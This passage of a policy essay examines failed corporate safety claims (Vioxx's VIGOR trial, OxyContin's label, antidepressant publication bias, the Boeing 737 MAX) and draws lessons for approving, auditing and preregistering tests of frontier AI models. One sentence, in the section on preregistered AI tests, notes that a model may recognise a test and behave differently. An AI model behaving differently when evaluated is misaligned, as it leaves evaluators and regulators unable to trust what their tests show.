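Common painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves inflammation, but blocking COX-1 removes some of the stomach's protection, which can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block only COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999, and it eventually earned more than $2.5 billion a year (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*).

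Merck wanted the FDA to remove the stomach warning from the label of Vioxx (rofecoxib), so it ran a large trial called VIGOR. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported the results in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The trial randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. Vioxx patients had 2.1 serious stomach problems per 100 patient-years, against 4.5 with naproxen. This was a real benefit, because stomach damage from painkillers like naproxen killed an estimated 16,500 Americans a year, according to a figure cited in the paper.

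But 0.4 percent of the Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen patients. Merck said this was because naproxen had protected people's hearts. That was plausible, because naproxen, like aspirin, blocks COX-1 and so makes it harder for blood cells called platelets to clump into a clot. It was also plausible that Vioxx was causing heart attacks. The body uses COX-2 to make a substance that discourages clotting, so a drug that blocks only COX-2 might make clots more likely.

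The trial had no placebo group, and without one nobody could tell these explanations apart. By the full count, there were 20 heart attacks among Vioxx patients and 4 among naproxen patients, over almost exactly the same number of patient-years. Suppose Merck had added an equally large group on dummy pills:

| Explanation | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on placebo (no such group) | Heart attacks on naproxen |
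|---|---|---|---|
| Naproxen prevents heart attacks and Vioxx has no effect | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Vioxx causes heart attacks and naproxen has no effect | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Vioxx doubles the risk and naproxen cuts it by 60 percent | 20 | 10 | 4 |

The explanations differ only in the results they predict for a placebo group, which Merck's trial did not have. More patients on the same two drugs would have made the five-to-one ratio more precise, but would not have shown which drug caused it.

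Merck had a good reason not to use a placebo in this trial, because it would have been cruel to leave people with painful arthritis untreated for most of a year. But it could have run a separate placebo trial in people who did not need a daily painkiller. In Senate testimony on how to avoid another Vioxx, Psaty (2004) proposed that large, long-term trials of a drug's main risks should come early in the approval process and include enough of the high-risk patients who are likely to take the drug. VIGOR had excluded anyone who had had a heart attack or bypass operation in the previous year.

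Even without a placebo group, the size of the gap was a reason to doubt Merck's explanation. If Vioxx was harmless, naproxen must have prevented four out of five heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. An FDA reviewer, Shari Targum, noted in February 2001 that no placebo-controlled trial of naproxen supported such an effect. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues later pooled observational studies in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004) and found that naproxen reduced heart attacks by about 14 percent. On that estimate, a placebo group would have had between four and five heart attacks, and Vioxx would still have raised the risk about fourfold.

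Because VIGOR had no placebo group, Mukherjee (2001) used the placebo patients from four older trials of aspirin. Their heart attack rate was 0.52 percent a year, compared with 0.74 percent for VIGOR's Vioxx patients. This was a sensible warning but weak proof, because the aspirin trials had enrolled mostly men without arthritis, while VIGOR's patients were mostly women with a disease that itself raises the risk of heart attacks. The comparison could also have helped Merck, since the naproxen patients' rate was only 0.15 percent, below the placebo rate.

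### What Merck knew, and what doctors read

Edward Scolnick, who ran Merck's research, saw the results in March 2000 and wrote in an e-mail that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there." He thought the way the drug worked had caused them, as the company had feared. He later said that reading more about naproxen had changed his mind, and Janet Woodcock of the FDA said in a PBS interview, *FDA's Dr. Janet Woodcock*, that Merck "really believed that the naproxen was protective." Scientists can sincerely adopt a theory that favors their product, which is one reason to test such theories.

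The journal article made Vioxx look safer to the doctors who read it. Berman points out that it gave the risk of stomach problems for Vioxx relative to naproxen, but the risk of heart attacks for naproxen relative to Vioxx. The relative risk of heart attacks therefore appeared as 0.2, which looks like a benefit of naproxen, instead of as a fivefold increase with Vioxx.

The article also left out three heart attacks, all among Vioxx patients. In December 2005 the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the article's authors had known about them more than four months before publication. Including the three cases changed the count from 17 to 4 to 20 to 4, which raised the ratio only from 4.25 to 5. The omission mattered more to the reassuring finding by Bombardier and colleagues that there was no significant difference among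 patients who did not already need aspirin for their hearts. In that group, the count was 9 to 4 without the three cases and 12 to 4 with them. Both comparisons involve too few cases to rule out chance.

The authors replied that the three heart attacks had happened after a cutoff date they had set in advance. The editors answered that the cutoff for heart problems fell a month earlier than the one for stomach problems, which favored Vioxx. The editors shared some of the blame, because they had known of the extra cases since 2001, when the FDA published fuller data, and had assumed for four years that the authors learned of them too late to include them.

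### After approval

Merck gave the FDA the VIGOR results in June 2000, but the label did not mention them until April 2002, a delay criticized in a statement to the Senate Finance Committee. Merck kept advertising the drug heavily during those 22 months. Woodcock told PBS that the FDA had "negotiated with Merck" over the label's wording.

The FDA had to negotiate because approving Vioxx in May 1999 had weakened its position. Before then, it could keep the drug off the market by remaining unconvinced. Afterward, it could not simply order a new warning, and to force the drug off the market it would have had to make its own case in a slow, formal proceeding. Ambiguous evidence therefore favored the company. In 2007, partly because of Vioxx, Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies.

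The FDA could also object to Merck's advertising, and in September 2001 it wrote that the company's promotional campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR (BioCentury, *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion*, 2001). Merck had told doctors that naproxen explained the result, and the agency replied that "the situation is not at all clear" (quoted in California Healthline, *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads*). A Merck lawyer later stressed that the letter "did not state that the agency believed that Vioxx caused cardiovascular events" (HarrisMartin, *Merck Defends Actions Prior to Vioxx Recall*). The lawyer was right, but Merck was now defending itself by saying that nobody had proven harm, a much weaker claim than patients expect of an approved drug.

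### A placebo group at last

The proof came from a trial of whether Vioxx could prevent bowel polyps, as Merck hoped, which the company could ethically test against a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports the results of this trial, which Merck called APPROVe. In it, 1,287 people received the standard long-term dose of Vioxx and 1,299 received a placebo. Forty-six people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems, compared with 26 on placebo, for a relative risk of 1.92 (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). A protective effect of naproxen could not explain the difference, because the comparison group was not taking it.

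Merck stopped the trial and withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol complained that the danger had come to light "only by happenstance." That is a little unfair, since Merck had planned to monitor heart problems in the trial. But if the company had not been looking for a new use for Vioxx, it might have sold the drug for years longer.

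Doctors could not have noticed the harm in their own practices. In the APPROVe trial, Vioxx caused about four extra heart attacks for every 1,000 people who took it for a year. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen one extra heart attack in about five years, among many that would have happened anyway.

The harm from Vioxx across millions of patients was large, though its size is uncertain. David Graham, an FDA scientist, told the Senate in November 2004 that Vioxx had caused heart attacks and strokes in 88,000 to 139,000 Americans, and that 30 to 40 percent of them had probably died (quoted in Pringle 2007). That implies about 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. Such estimates multiply the extra risk by the number of users, so they depend heavily on how long people took the drug, at what dose, and how sick they already were.

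Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier. They calculated that by the end of 2000 the randomized trials together already showed that the drug more than doubled the risk of a heart attack. Nearly half of the heart attacks in that calculation came from VIGOR, so the dispute over naproxen also affected their result. They found little sign that the result differed with the comparison drug, but with only 52 heart attacks they could easily have missed a difference. The evidence in 2000 therefore justified a new trial and a prominent warning more clearly than a withdrawal.

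In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the Vioxx lawsuits, after winning most of the cases that had reached a jury. In 2011 it agreed to pay another $950 million and plead guilty to a misdemeanor for promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Together these payments equaled a little over two years of Vioxx sales. Vioxx depended on the claim that it was safe, but Merck as a whole did not, because it had other drugs to sell.

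### One sentence on the OxyContin label

The FDA approved OxyContin in December 1995. Each tablet contains oxycodone, a strong opioid, and releases it slowly over about 12 hours. The original label included the statement that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug."

Purdue had tested OxyContin as a pain treatment but had run no clinical trial on whether people would abuse it less than other opioids. The idea made some sense, because people who misuse opioids usually want a rapid high and a whole tablet released the drug slowly. But someone who crushed a 40-milligram tablet could take as much oxycodone at once as in eight ordinary 5-milligram pills. The same label carried a warning that crushing the tablets could release a dangerous dose.

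On an FDA-approved label, "is believed to reduce" looked like a finding, but it is harder to refute than any of the heater firm's four claims. It doesn't name the believers or say how large the reduction is, and a critic could disprove it only by showing that nobody held the belief.

OxyContin's original label said that the drug's delayed absorption was believed to reduce its potential for abuse, and Purdue's sales representatives made stronger claims. In 2007 the company acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that some employees had told doctors OxyContin was less addictive and less prone to abuse than other opioids. Some had also said the drug was harder to extract for injection, although a company study had shown that a user could draw about 68 percent of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet into a syringe. Annual sales rose from about $48 million in 1996 to more than $1 billion in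 2000. The sentence about delayed absorption stayed on the label until 2001, when Purdue replaced it with a strong warning about abuse.

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty and admitted to marketing OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and together they and the company paid about $634 million. A conviction of Purdue Pharma itself could have excluded it from federal health programs such as Medicare, and it might not have survived the loss of their business. Because the affiliate pleaded guilty instead, Purdue Pharma avoided that risk and went on selling OxyContin. In 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies, which included defrauding the United States and paying illegal kickbacks, but by then it was already bankrupt.

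Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, offered to pay billions of dollars toward a settlement if a bankruptcy court would protect them from further lawsuits. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the bankruptcy court could not give them that protection without the consent of the people suing. A judge approved a new settlement of about $7.4 billion in November 2025. Under it, the family gives up the company, and a successor called Knoa Pharma takes over its business for public benefit. People who reject the settlement can still sue the Sacklers.

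Purdue was one of several causes of the opioid epidemic. Other companies also promoted opioids, and heroin and illegal fentanyl later killed far more people than OxyContin did. But the sentence on OxyContin's label shows how an untested claim can pass through a strict approval process. The FDA required trials of pain relief, but it approved the label's statement about abuse without a trial.

### What the FDA saw and doctors didn't

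Merck's missing heart attacks were part of a wider problem. Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for each trial in the medical journals:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
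| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

In the published articles, 94 percent of the trials appeared positive, compared with 51 percent in the FDA's analysis. The articles also made the drugs' average benefit look about a third larger than it was.

In the 11 trials that journals presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgment, the researchers emphasized a different result from the one they had planned to use. This is an easy way to make a useless drug look effective. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 5 percent chance of appearing significant by luck, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear significant. The FDA could spot the switch because it had the original plans.

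Turner and colleagues could not determine whether companies had withheld the bad results or journals had rejected them. The antidepressants beat placebo on average even in the FDA's data, but doctors were choosing treatments based on much more favorable evidence than the regulator had. Cigarette companies misled people by choosing which research to pay for, whereas here the useful research existed but did not reach the people who needed it.

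Medical journals began to require public registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 law required companies to report many results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. They found that journals had accurately reported 47 percent of the trials without positive results, up from 11 percent for the older drugs. All 14 trials of levomilnacipran and vortioxetine had public registry numbers and appeared in journals. Five negative trials of vilazodone had no registry numbers, and none appeared in journals. Registration probably helped, but the newer trials were also about three times as large, and 30 trials are too few to prove the cause.

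### Should AI models need approval?

*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell's paper "An FDA for AI?", calls for "earnest consideration" of approval regulation for frontier AI models. It lists three urgent preparations for the next few years and four more that should be well under way before regulators apply approval regulation to them.

This caution is sensible, because the FDA's system depends on defining what a drug is for and what counts as success or harm. Heart attacks, for example, are the harm that doctors fear, and researchers can count them. AI can fit this system when its use is narrow. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI. If a device looks for tumors in scans, researchers can check whether it finds them. A frontier model, by contrast, writes software, gives medical advice and answers questions about viruses,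 and the catastrophes that regulators most want to prevent have never happened. Developers therefore test for abilities that might lead to a catastrophe, and somebody has to judge how closely those abilities are connected to it.

A developer can still use the design of a drug trial to test for some risks. To find out whether a model would help people make a biological weapon, it could give some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills. As with Vioxx, the result depends on what the model is compared with. Suppose volunteers complete 10 percent of the steps with the internet alone, 40 percent with last year's model and 45 percent with the new one. A developer that compares the two models can truthfully report an increase of five points, even though the new model adds 35 points over the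 internet alone. The smaller number helps in deciding whether releasing the new model would increase the risk, but it doesn't show whether either model is safe.

Requiring approval only before an AI system is sold might also be too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers will use their most advanced systems internally first and may never sell some of them. Drug regulation offers a partial answer, because a company must notify the FDA before it tests a drug on people. Regulators could likewise require a developer to notify them before it gives a new model broad access to the company's own computers.

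AI models also keep changing after release, whereas a drug stays the same after approval. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and want its conclusions to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold. They propose private auditors with access to confidential information, instead of relying entirely on a government agency for expertise. That would be quicker to set up than an FDA for AI. But the companies might pay the auditors, and an auditor can't keep a product off the market unless a regulator, customer or insurer acts on its report. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the proposal, though the paper does recommend rules against companies shopping around for a favorable auditor.

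Approval also has drawbacks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had more than halved the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better. Critics replied that the decline had begun earlier and also occurred in other countries. Still, patients die waiting for useful drugs, and a slow approval process for AI would delay benefits too. It would also favor the largest developers, which could most easily handle the paperwork.

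Registration would be much cheaper and would not require regulators to agree on how safe a model must be. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders often cannot tell whether a developer has softened or withheld bad findings. Suppose a dangerous model has a 70 percent chance of failing each of four independent tests. It would have a 76 percent chance of passing at least one, so a developer that could choose afterward which test to emphasize would usually have something reassuring to report.

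To prevent this, a developer could file a plan with an outside body before testing begins. The plan would specify the model version, the tests, the number of attempts, the comparison, and the result that would count as crossing a threshold. The developer would have to account for every test in the plan, including any it abandoned. Such a plan would have made it easier to judge Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, because readers could have seen which measures the company chose before it saw the results.

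Registering a test in advance would not fix a flawed design. Merck planned VIGOR in advance, and its plan did not include a placebo group. Registration also would not help when a model recognizes a test and behaves differently, a problem that does not arise when testing a drug's effect on arteries. Independent experts would have to criticize the plans before testing began, while a developer could still add a missing comparison.

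Some test plans would be dangerous to publish, especially those about biological weapons. The FDA has long based its decisions on company data that it keeps confidential, and an AI registry could likewise keep sensitive details sealed. The public would still see how many tests a developer had promised and how many it had reported, so people could ask about any that were missing.

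## The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every American airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. As with prescription drugs, the manufacturer has to show that its product is safe. But the FAA lets some of the manufacturer's own employees judge whether the evidence is good enough. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people.

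### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's employees do part of the regulator's checking. At Boeing, the FAA called these employees authorized representatives. They decided whether a system met the FAA's rules and signed on the agency's behalf. But Boeing paid them, a Boeing vice president was in charge of them, and a program that the FAA set up in 2005 had reduced the agency's say in who they were. A representative who delayed an aircraft for the FAA was therefore acting against the interests of the company that decided on promotions.

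The FAA had delegated certification work for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and the engineers who design a system usually understand it best. Regulators in other countries also delegate. The FAA planned to hand over routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and that Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016.

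Those numbers don't show which tasks mattered. The weakness was that the FAA depended on Boeing to tell it when a system was new and dangerous, and without that information it wouldn't know to review the system itself. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

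### A new aircraft that pilots already knew

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It told airlines that the MAX flew so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without practicing in a simulator. Skipping simulator training would save airlines money, and few MAX simulators existed.

In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing about $391 million if Southwest bought them all. In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that pilots would not need simulator training. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 later wrote of a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." The FAA required only a computer course,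 which it estimated would take about two hours.

Boeing could have afforded to lose this claim, since even $391 million was only about 2 percent of its gross profit in 2018. It needed the FAA's approval, which depended on the aircraft being safe. Yet managers made design choices to protect the less important claim. In 2013, for example, they rejected a backup speed indicator because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

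### What the software did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The MAX had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

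The first version of MCAS activated only at high speed, and only if a second kind of sensor also detected unusual forces on the aircraft. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the second sensor requirement. A stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so a larger movement made sense. But the stabilizer could move only about 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, and MCAS could activate again seconds after a pilot corrected it. If the pilot did not fully undo each movement, a false reading could cause MCAS to move the stabilizer close to its limit.

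Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer about 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1 degree in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in a little over nine. In a simulator in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic".

The reaction time mattered because the FAA sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects:

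| Effect of the failure | How often it may happen |
|---|---|
| Major: more work for the crew, or minor injuries | Once in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a few deaths | Once in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Once in a billion flight hours, and never from a single failure |

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to correct it. A single sensor can meet the standard for a major failure. If Boeing had believed its test pilot and rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have used a single sensor, however reliable. Boeing's assumption about pilots therefore determined how much hardware MCAS needed and how closely anyone had to examine it.

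### The right questions, inside the company

In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan. In 2015 a representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing kept the design.

In March 2016, hours after its managers approved the stronger version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn about the stronger version until after the first crash. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis for the new version. The chief project engineer, who had approved the change, told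 the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed ten seconds to respond.

After a test flight that June, a representative raised concerns about false sensor readings and MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. The ten-second test appeared in six internal documents, and at least four representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

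The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the fault until after the first crash.

The rules allowed some of this silence, since they did not require representatives to tell the FAA everything they knew. Delegation had put knowledgeable people in a position to question the design, and they had asked about the faults that later mattered most, but the FAA never heard their questions.

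### The estimate between the crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia set off MCAS. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, told the crew to cut the power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had been right that pilots could stop MCAS, but the first crew needed help to do so and the second crew failed.

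On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, after deleting a reference to MCAS from the draft. The agency finished estimating the remaining risk on December 3, according to FlightGlobal. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) explains that the agency expected 15.4 more fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody fixed the MAX, based on a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. It expected those accidents to kill more than 2,900 people.

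The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A year later Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why, and said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents. Stephen Dickson, by then head of the FAA, answered that the agency had believed its directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

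The FAA's decision is easier to understand if we look only at the months Boeing needed for the repair. If each aircraft flies for about 30 years, the estimate implies about one crash per 10,000 aircraft-years. A few hundred MAXs were in service that winter, so the chance of a crash in the next four months would have been about 1 percent. That was still a large risk to accept, since an average crash would kill about 190 people.

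The true risk was probably much higher. DeFazio said the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds. So far, pilots had done much worse. The FAA could expect crews to do better now that they had its directive, but it was still relying on their quick reactions to make up for a bad design.

On March 10, 2019, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer, as the directive advised, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabilizer back by hand. They had left the engines near takeoff power, which made this harder. They then restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

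### Grounding, reform and four missing bolts

The FAA spent 20 months reviewing the flight-control system before it let the MAX fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once per event, and pilots can overpower it. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had recommended that January. Boeing had worked hard to protect its claim that 737 pilots could fly the MAX without this training, but airlines kept buying the plane after the company gave up that claim. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, roughly 50 times the most it would have owed Southwest if the MAX had required simulator training.

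In its September 2020 report, the committee blamed Boeing for faulty assumptions, schedule pressure, and concealment. It also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own experts, including on the MAX's rudder cables. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but they drew on about 600,000 pages of records. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee reasoned that if this was true, the rules were inadequate.

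In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now give the FAA critical safety information, and the FAA must approve the individual manufacturer employees who act on its behalf. The FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a critical new feature.

The law dealt mainly with design, and Boeing's next serious failure was in its factory. On January 5, 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts were missing because workers had removed the panel during a repair and put it back without them. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. The FAA then limited how many MAXs Boeing could build.

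Boeing has kept most of its delegated powers, under a three-year renewal that began in June 2025. In 2019 the FAA took away Boeing's authority to issue the final safety certificate for each finished MAX. It returned part of that authority in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks. That month the FAA also proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, alleging, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

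The criminal case against Boeing ended without a conviction. In 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS, but agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. The government then agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. The judge dismissed the case in November 2025, although he doubted that dismissal served the public. Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to revive it. The only employee to stand trial, former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, was acquitted in 2022.

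### How aviation learns from accidents

The MAX crashes were exceptional. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per passenger on American commercial flights had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights. The FAA delegated much of its work throughout those years, so delegation does not inevitably lead to disaster.

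Independent investigation deserves some of the credit. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American accidents but does not certify aircraft, so it has no approvals of its own to defend. Airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to it immediately. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA's reporting system, and doing so gives them some protection from penalties. Investigators therefore hear about many errors that did not end in a crash.

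Flight hours also let anyone check a manufacturer's predictions. Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk of a catastrophic failure, as they do for reactors. But airlines know how long their aircraft have flown. The MAX fleet had flown for well under a million hours before the Lion Air crash. If fatal MCAS failures had been as rare as the FAA requires catastrophic failures to be, the chance of even one by then would have been less than one in a thousand. One crash was therefore enough to show that the analysis was probably wrong, though not enough to predict how soon another would happen.

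The European Union and California now require AI developers to report certain serious incidents, but neither created an independent investigator like the safety board. AI also lacks a standard measure like the flight hour. A developer could count harmful answers per million conversations, but chatting and running a company's software expose people to very different dangers.

### Who checks an AI developer's tests?

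Boeing's authorized representatives had a formal duty to the FAA. AI developers also test their own products, but their testers do not act for a regulator and usually answer only to the company. Outside reviewers are more independent, but they work on terms the developer has accepted, as METR did when it let Anthropic redact its report. Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees such terms, and that developers can strongly influence when a review happens, what it covers and what the reviewers publish.

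Their proposal of January 2026 therefore includes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine particular systems. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. It recommends that the leading developers reach this level soon. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

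The history of MCAS supports a move to the second level. An auditor who saw only Boeing's description for the FAA would have seen MCAS presented as a modest addition to a familiar system. One who could read internal documents and interview engineers might have found the ten-second test. The proposal also calls for new reviews after major changes, and the MCAS redesign of March 2016 would clearly have warranted one.

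Boeing's representatives already had access, and it was not enough. An AI auditor also needs a duty to report serious concerns to someone outside the company, and protection from retaliation for doing so. Brundage and colleagues partly address these needs. They want auditors to choose their own criteria, and they want a government-backed body that could discipline bad auditors. They also suggest giving some regulators the full reports. Lawmakers who write audit rules, as Illinois has done, could make this disclosure compulsory for the most serious findings.

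Kierans and colleagues propose aviation software as a model for AI documentation. Its developers must keep records that connect each requirement to the code, so that regulators can audit them. Kierans and colleagues argue that this has helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Such records help find code that does not do what its designers asked. But the problem with MCAS was its specification, which the software largely followed when it responded to false readings. AI developers would also have more trouble keeping such records, because they train a model's behavior instead of writing it line by line.

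### Why airlines stopped advertising safety

Airlines seldom make safety claims to passengers. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work in their advertisements, any of which might make people think of a crash. But in the 1980s, during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats, Pan Am assured passengers of its security. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, and 270 people died. The security expert Glen Winn said this led the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

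Gioino thinks Anthropic is making Pan Am's mistake. She argues that talk of safety reassures engineers and business customers but reminds everyone else that AI might be dangerous. One Anthropic television advertisement showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. Her argument is plausible as marketing advice, but the polls she cites show only that the public distrusts AI, not that Anthropic's warnings are the reason. Amodei attributes the distrust to the industry's failure to deliver enough of the benefits it has promised.

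Airlines also didn't need to say much about safety because other people were checking it. A nervous passenger in 1989 could rely on the FAA's certificates and the safety board's published investigations. If Anthropic stopped discussing the dangers of its models, the public would lose one of its main sources of information about those dangers.

The airlines' habit of not claiming to be safer than one another has another advantage, and AI developers might want to copy it. It makes it easier for American airlines to pool data about their mistakes and near misses, as they now do. A developer that advertises itself as the safe choice has more to lose by admitting its mistakes to rivals, and less reason to help them avoid the same ones.

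## What the cases have in common, and what they cannot prove

In all seven cases, a business relied on a safety claim that later failed. The table compares the cases on the five questions, counting the two drugs as one case. The last column gives the number of years from the first serious evidence against the claim until the company gave it up or an accident, court or regulator made it useless.

| Case | Claim, and what rested on it | Who held the evidence | Who had to prove what | How the claim failed | What was lost | Years |
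|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline | No proven harm to the public; freedom to sell | Mostly an industry-funded laboratory | Critics had to prove harm until the 1970s | Outside scientists, then the EPA | The road market | 11 (1965–1976) |
| Cigarettes | No proof of cancer; customers, mild laws and victories in court | Outside scientists on cancer, the companies on nicotine | Smokers and officials had to prove harm | Outside studies, leaked papers, lawsuits | About $206 billion and many customers | 49 (1950–1999) |
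| American reactors | A severe accident is very unlikely; licenses and the liability cap | The industry and its regulator | Owners had to satisfy the regulator | Three Mile Island | One reactor, and most of a year of new operating licenses | 1.5 (1977–1979) |
| Nuclear waste | A repository will be ready in time; new licenses and renewals | Mostly public | The regulator had to justify its forecast | Missed dates and a lawsuit | Two years of final license decisions | 22 (1990–2012) |
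| Fukushima | A severe accident will not happen; consent of towns and courts | TEPCO | Residents who sued had to show danger | A tsunami | The plant, and control of the company | 9 (2002–2011) |
| Vioxx and OxyContin | No proven heart risk; less prone to abuse; FDA approval and doctors' trust | The makers, and partly the FDA | The makers before approval, in practice the FDA afterward | Merck's placebo trial; widespread abuse of OxyContin | Vioxx, billions in settlements, the Sacklers' ownership of Purdue | About 5 for each (2000–2004, 1995–2001) |
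| Boeing 737 MAX | The design meets FAA standards; certification | Boeing | Boeing, partly to its own employees | Two crashes | 20 months of flights and about $20 billion | 6 (2012–2019) |

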